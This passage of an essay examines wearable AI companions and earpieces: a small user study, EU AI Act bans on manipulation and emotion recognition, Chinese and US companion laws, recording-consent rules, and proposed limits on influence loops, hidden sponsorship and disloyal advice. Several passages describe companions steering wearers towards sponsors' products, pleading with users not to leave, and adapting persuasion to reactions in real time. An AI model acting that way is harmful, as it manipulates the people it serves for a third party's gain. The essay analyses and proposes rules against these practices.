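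Six people tried the device for 12 to 30 minutes while studying a text or working at a whiteboard, then answered a survey and described the experience. Taking the device off felt like a clear end to the session, but putting it on did not feel like a beginning, and one participant felt that the session began only when they pressed it. Participants felt more in control because they used the device when they chose to. They also had to retake failed photographs, felt uncomfortable using the device around other people, and were interested in having it offer more help unasked.

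The study had no group with an always-on device, so it can't show that The Pen leaves people with more control than such a device would. Tussa and Heredia measured how people felt but did not test whether they accepted bad advice. A half-hour session is also too short for habits to form.

Always-on devices have some advantages. One of the researchers who wore VisionClaw could decide to save a conversation after it had begun, which The Pen's wearer could do only if they already had it on and recording. But a device in a pocket won't summarise a partner's therapy session, as Cox's Apple Watch did. The Pen would be almost useless in the salary meeting, because the employee would have to ask for help aloud. They would have to consult it beforehand, when they still had time to check what it told them.

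If people dislike friction, a company that adds it may lose customers to one that doesn't. That is a reason to consider legal protection, though existing laws deal mostly with manipulation, emotion inference and disclosure.

### What the EU forbids

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Regulators do not have to prove that the company intended to distort anyone's behaviour, only that the technique had that effect.

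The harm condition excludes much of what a sponsor might pay for. Being talked into $140 running shoes is hardly significant harm. An employee who settles for a salary of $83,000 instead of $87,000 loses $4,000 a year, which is closer to significant harm, but the employee would have to show that the earpiece caused the loss. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

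The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to workers but not customers, so a call centre may track how its callers feel, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a device may warn a driver who is getting tired. Software may also detect that someone is smiling, but concluding that they are happy counts as emotion recognition, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

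Since August 2, 2026, anyone who uses emotion recognition professionally has had to tell the people exposed to it, but private users have no such duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that professional users need not explain the purpose. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that telling people does not make a banned use lawful.

For devices people might wear, the rules work out roughly like this:

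| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| An employer gives staff earpieces that infer stress from their voices | Forbidden, except for medical or safety reasons |
| A shop gives staff glasses that infer customers' moods from their faces | Lawful if the shop tells the customers |
| A wearer's own companion infers a friend's mood at dinner | Lawful, with no duty to tell the friend |
| An employee's own earpiece infers a manager's mood in a pay meeting | Unclear |
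| A companion steers its wearer towards a sponsor's shoes | Probably outside the ban on manipulation |

It is unclear whether the pay meeting counts as professional activity, because the European Commission treats "occupational" activity as professional, and an employee's pay is both an occupational and a private matter. If it does count, the ban on emotion inference at work might apply to the employee's own earpiece, which would be odd for a rule meant largely to protect workers from their employers.

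The manager has no right under the Act to know that the employee's words came from a machine. Companies must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, and the law firm Covington lists AI companions among the systems covered. But this duty applies only when the AI communicates directly, not "through a human intermediary". An employee who repeats the AI's words is such an intermediary, so the rule protects only the employee, who already knows about the AI.

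The exemption for private use does not cover the company that makes the device. According to the law firm William Fry, emotion recognition is always either forbidden or "high-risk", a category for which the Act requires companies to manage risks, test accuracy and provide for human oversight. Those requirements are not yet in force. Regulation 2026/1744, published in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026, postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The new date for this kind of system is December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

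Even then, the rules will not cover some devices. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. A companion that infers sadness only from the words in a transcript, and not from how the wearer said them, falls outside the definition, though it could still infer a great deal about its wearer's moods.

### Companion laws in China and the United States

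In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for comment on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The rules would forbid companies to make emotional dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, or to use "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions. Companies would have to let users leave easily, which would rule out the pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. They would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

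The draft would also require companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. Final rules can differ from a draft, but this one shows that a law meant to protect people from mood-reading AI could itself require the AI to monitor their moods.

The American laws require less. New York's law, in force since November 5, 2025, applies to AI that simulates a lasting human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal conversation. Companies must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours during a long one, that they are not talking to a human. They must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service.

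California's law, SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Companies must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are children to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

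Both laws deal more with artificial friends than with advisers. They probably cover the Friend pendant if it works as its maker describes. They might not cover an earpiece sold to make its wearer more effective at work, because both have exceptions for productivity tools. Neither law forbids slanted advice or protects a manager who doesn't know about the earpiece.

Looking for suicidal statements in what a user says or writes is far less intrusive than estimating everyone's mood all day, which would also produce many false alarms. Even a well-meant estimate can be misused, since a company could use a record of when a wearer is lonely to decide when to call for help or when to sell them something. Research on friction has the same problem, because Xu and colleagues propose tracking people's eye movements, pupils and brain activity to tell whether friction is making them think or merely confusing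 them.

Some protections don't need mood data. A device needs only a clock to give a two-hour reminder, and a company can keep its companion's goodbyes short without knowing how anyone feels. If a law requires mood sensing, it could also require the device to process the data itself, delete it quickly and never use it for sales.

### Whether the device counts as a second listener

Older laws on recording give bystanders some protection. United States federal law lets people secretly record a conversation they take part in, unless they do it to commit a crime or a civil wrong. New York and most other states have the same kind of rule, but California and roughly ten others generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent. The employee could record the salary meeting secretly in New York, but would normally need the manager's permission in California. Germany makes it a crime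 to record someone's private speech without permission.

One-party consent covers only conversations that the wearer takes part in, so it would not cover a therapy session in the next room. Whether recording that session would break the law depends on whether the speakers could reasonably expect privacy and whether the wearer meant to record them. A barista talking across a counter has a weaker claim to privacy than a patient. Deleting the sound afterwards may not help, because the federal law covers acquiring the contents of a conversation with a device, as well as storing them.

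Register (2024), in an essay about the Friend pendant on an Oxford University ethics blog, suggests thinking of such a device either as an enhancement of its wearer, like sharper ears and a better memory, or as a separate observer. An enhancement would still reduce other people's privacy, because we often rely on those nearby not to listen or not to remember. If the device is a separate observer, anyone who confides in the wearer has also confided in the device.

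If the earpiece is an enhancement, using it in the salary meeting is like taking notes, which hardly anyone asks permission to do. If it is a separate observer, using it is more like having a friend listen in on an open phone line, which most managers would expect to be told about. Register suggests treating the device as a person for this purpose, and not bringing it to a social gathering uninvited. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* adds that an AI can threaten privacy without being conscious, since it can still collect and infer personal information.

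Courts applying California law have faced a similar question about software that companies use on websites and phone calls. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge treated a software supplier as an extension of the company using its software, like a tape recorder. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), another judge let a case against Google proceed over AI that monitored customer service calls, because Google allegedly could use the contents of the calls for its own purposes.

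Neither case was about a wearable, but the test in the Google case would suit one well. Under that test, an earpiece that processes everything itself and sends nothing to its maker would count as part of the wearer's equipment. If the maker could train new models on the manager's voice, it would count as a second listener.

A manager can also consent to being recorded without knowing what else the device does. A recording light like the one on Amazon's Bee doesn't show that software is estimating the manager's mood or writing the employee's next sentence. A manager who agrees to "a device that takes notes" hasn't agreed to either of those uses.

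### A ban on influence loops

Rosenberg has called for rules against conversational AI that adjusts its persuasion to a person's reactions in real time. Under such a ban, the earpiece in the shoe shop could not switch its pitch from cushioning to durability because it heard the wearer hesitate. But a company could still write a persuasive script in advance. The chatbot that promoted sponsored books so successfully did not need to adjust to people's reactions in real time. A company could also test different wordings on thousands of wearers and then use the most persuasive one on everyone, unless the ban covered that too.

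A broad ban would also prohibit a companion that learns how to get its wearer to go for a walk. Lawmakers could exempt goals the wearer has chosen, but a company might then ask every new customer to agree to a goal such as "discovering products you'll love". A workable exemption would have to require a specific goal that the wearer could change at any time, and forbid the company to profit from how the wearer reaches it.

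Outsiders would need lengthy testing to detect a breach, for instance by having actors react differently to the same device. An inspector with access to the company's computers could detect it faster by checking what the software is trained to maximise and which of the wearer's reactions it stores. Regulators would therefore need the power to demand records of both, and the law would need to require companies to keep them.

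### Telling wearers who pays

Hidden advertising is already unlawful in many situations in the EU and the United States, so a duty to disclose sponsors would mostly adapt existing rules to spoken advice. The wearer might hear "sponsored" before a recommendation, which would be cheap and would let people discount advice when they cared who had paid for it. But in the book experiment, a warning and labels made little difference to what people chose, so disclosure would probably inform wearers more than it would change their decisions.

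It could also miss interests that involve no sponsor. For example, Amazon's device could recommend something from Amazon's own shop without any other company paying for it. A useful rule would cover any way the adviser's owner gains from the wearer's choice.

This duty is easier to enforce than a ban on loops because payments leave contracts and invoices. Without those records, an investigator could compare a device's recommendations with those of a version that has no sponsors. Suppose the version without sponsors recommends a sponsor's products 20% of the time. If the suspect device recommends them 61% of the time, about 19 test conversations with each version would usually reveal the difference, according to the formula for comparing two wordings. If it recommends them 22% of the time, the investigator would need about 6,500 with each. A company with millions of wearers could still earn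 a lot from that two-percentage-point difference.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors owe their clients and patients a duty of loyalty, and some legal scholars would extend it to technology companies. Jack Balkin (2016) proposed treating companies that hold a lot of personal data as "information fiduciaries". Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog (2021) argued for a duty not to use people's data or design technology in ways that conflict with their best interests. Such a duty would cover slanted advice, emotional appeals to stay when the wearer says goodbye, and an employer's assistant that talks staff out of joining a union, whether or not the device used a loop.

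Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) replied that such a duty would conflict with how these companies make money. A company that depends on advertising needs its users' attention, whereas a doctor doesn't usually earn more by keeping a patient in the room. The company's directors also have duties to shareholders. This objection is strong against a vague duty added to an unchanged business, but weaker against a company that sells earpieces outright or by subscription, because its customers are the people it would have to serve.

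It would also be hard to prove that a particular piece of advice was disloyal. If an earpiece suggests taking $83,000, the advice may be disloyal or sensibly cautious, depending partly on how much the employee values a quiet life. Trust law avoids this difficulty by generally forbidding trustees to profit from their position without permission, even if the beneficiary loses nothing, so a court can look for a conflict of interest instead of judging whether each decision was good. The same rule for companions would forbid the company that owns the adviser to take money from anyone with a stake in the wearer's choice, unless the wearer had given informed and specific consent. Investigators could then look for breaches in the company's accounts.

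A court enforcing a duty of loyalty could stop an employer from paying to have an employee's AI companion suggest a salary of "eighty-three". But the duty would not make the employee work out what they want before the companion suggests "eighty-seven".
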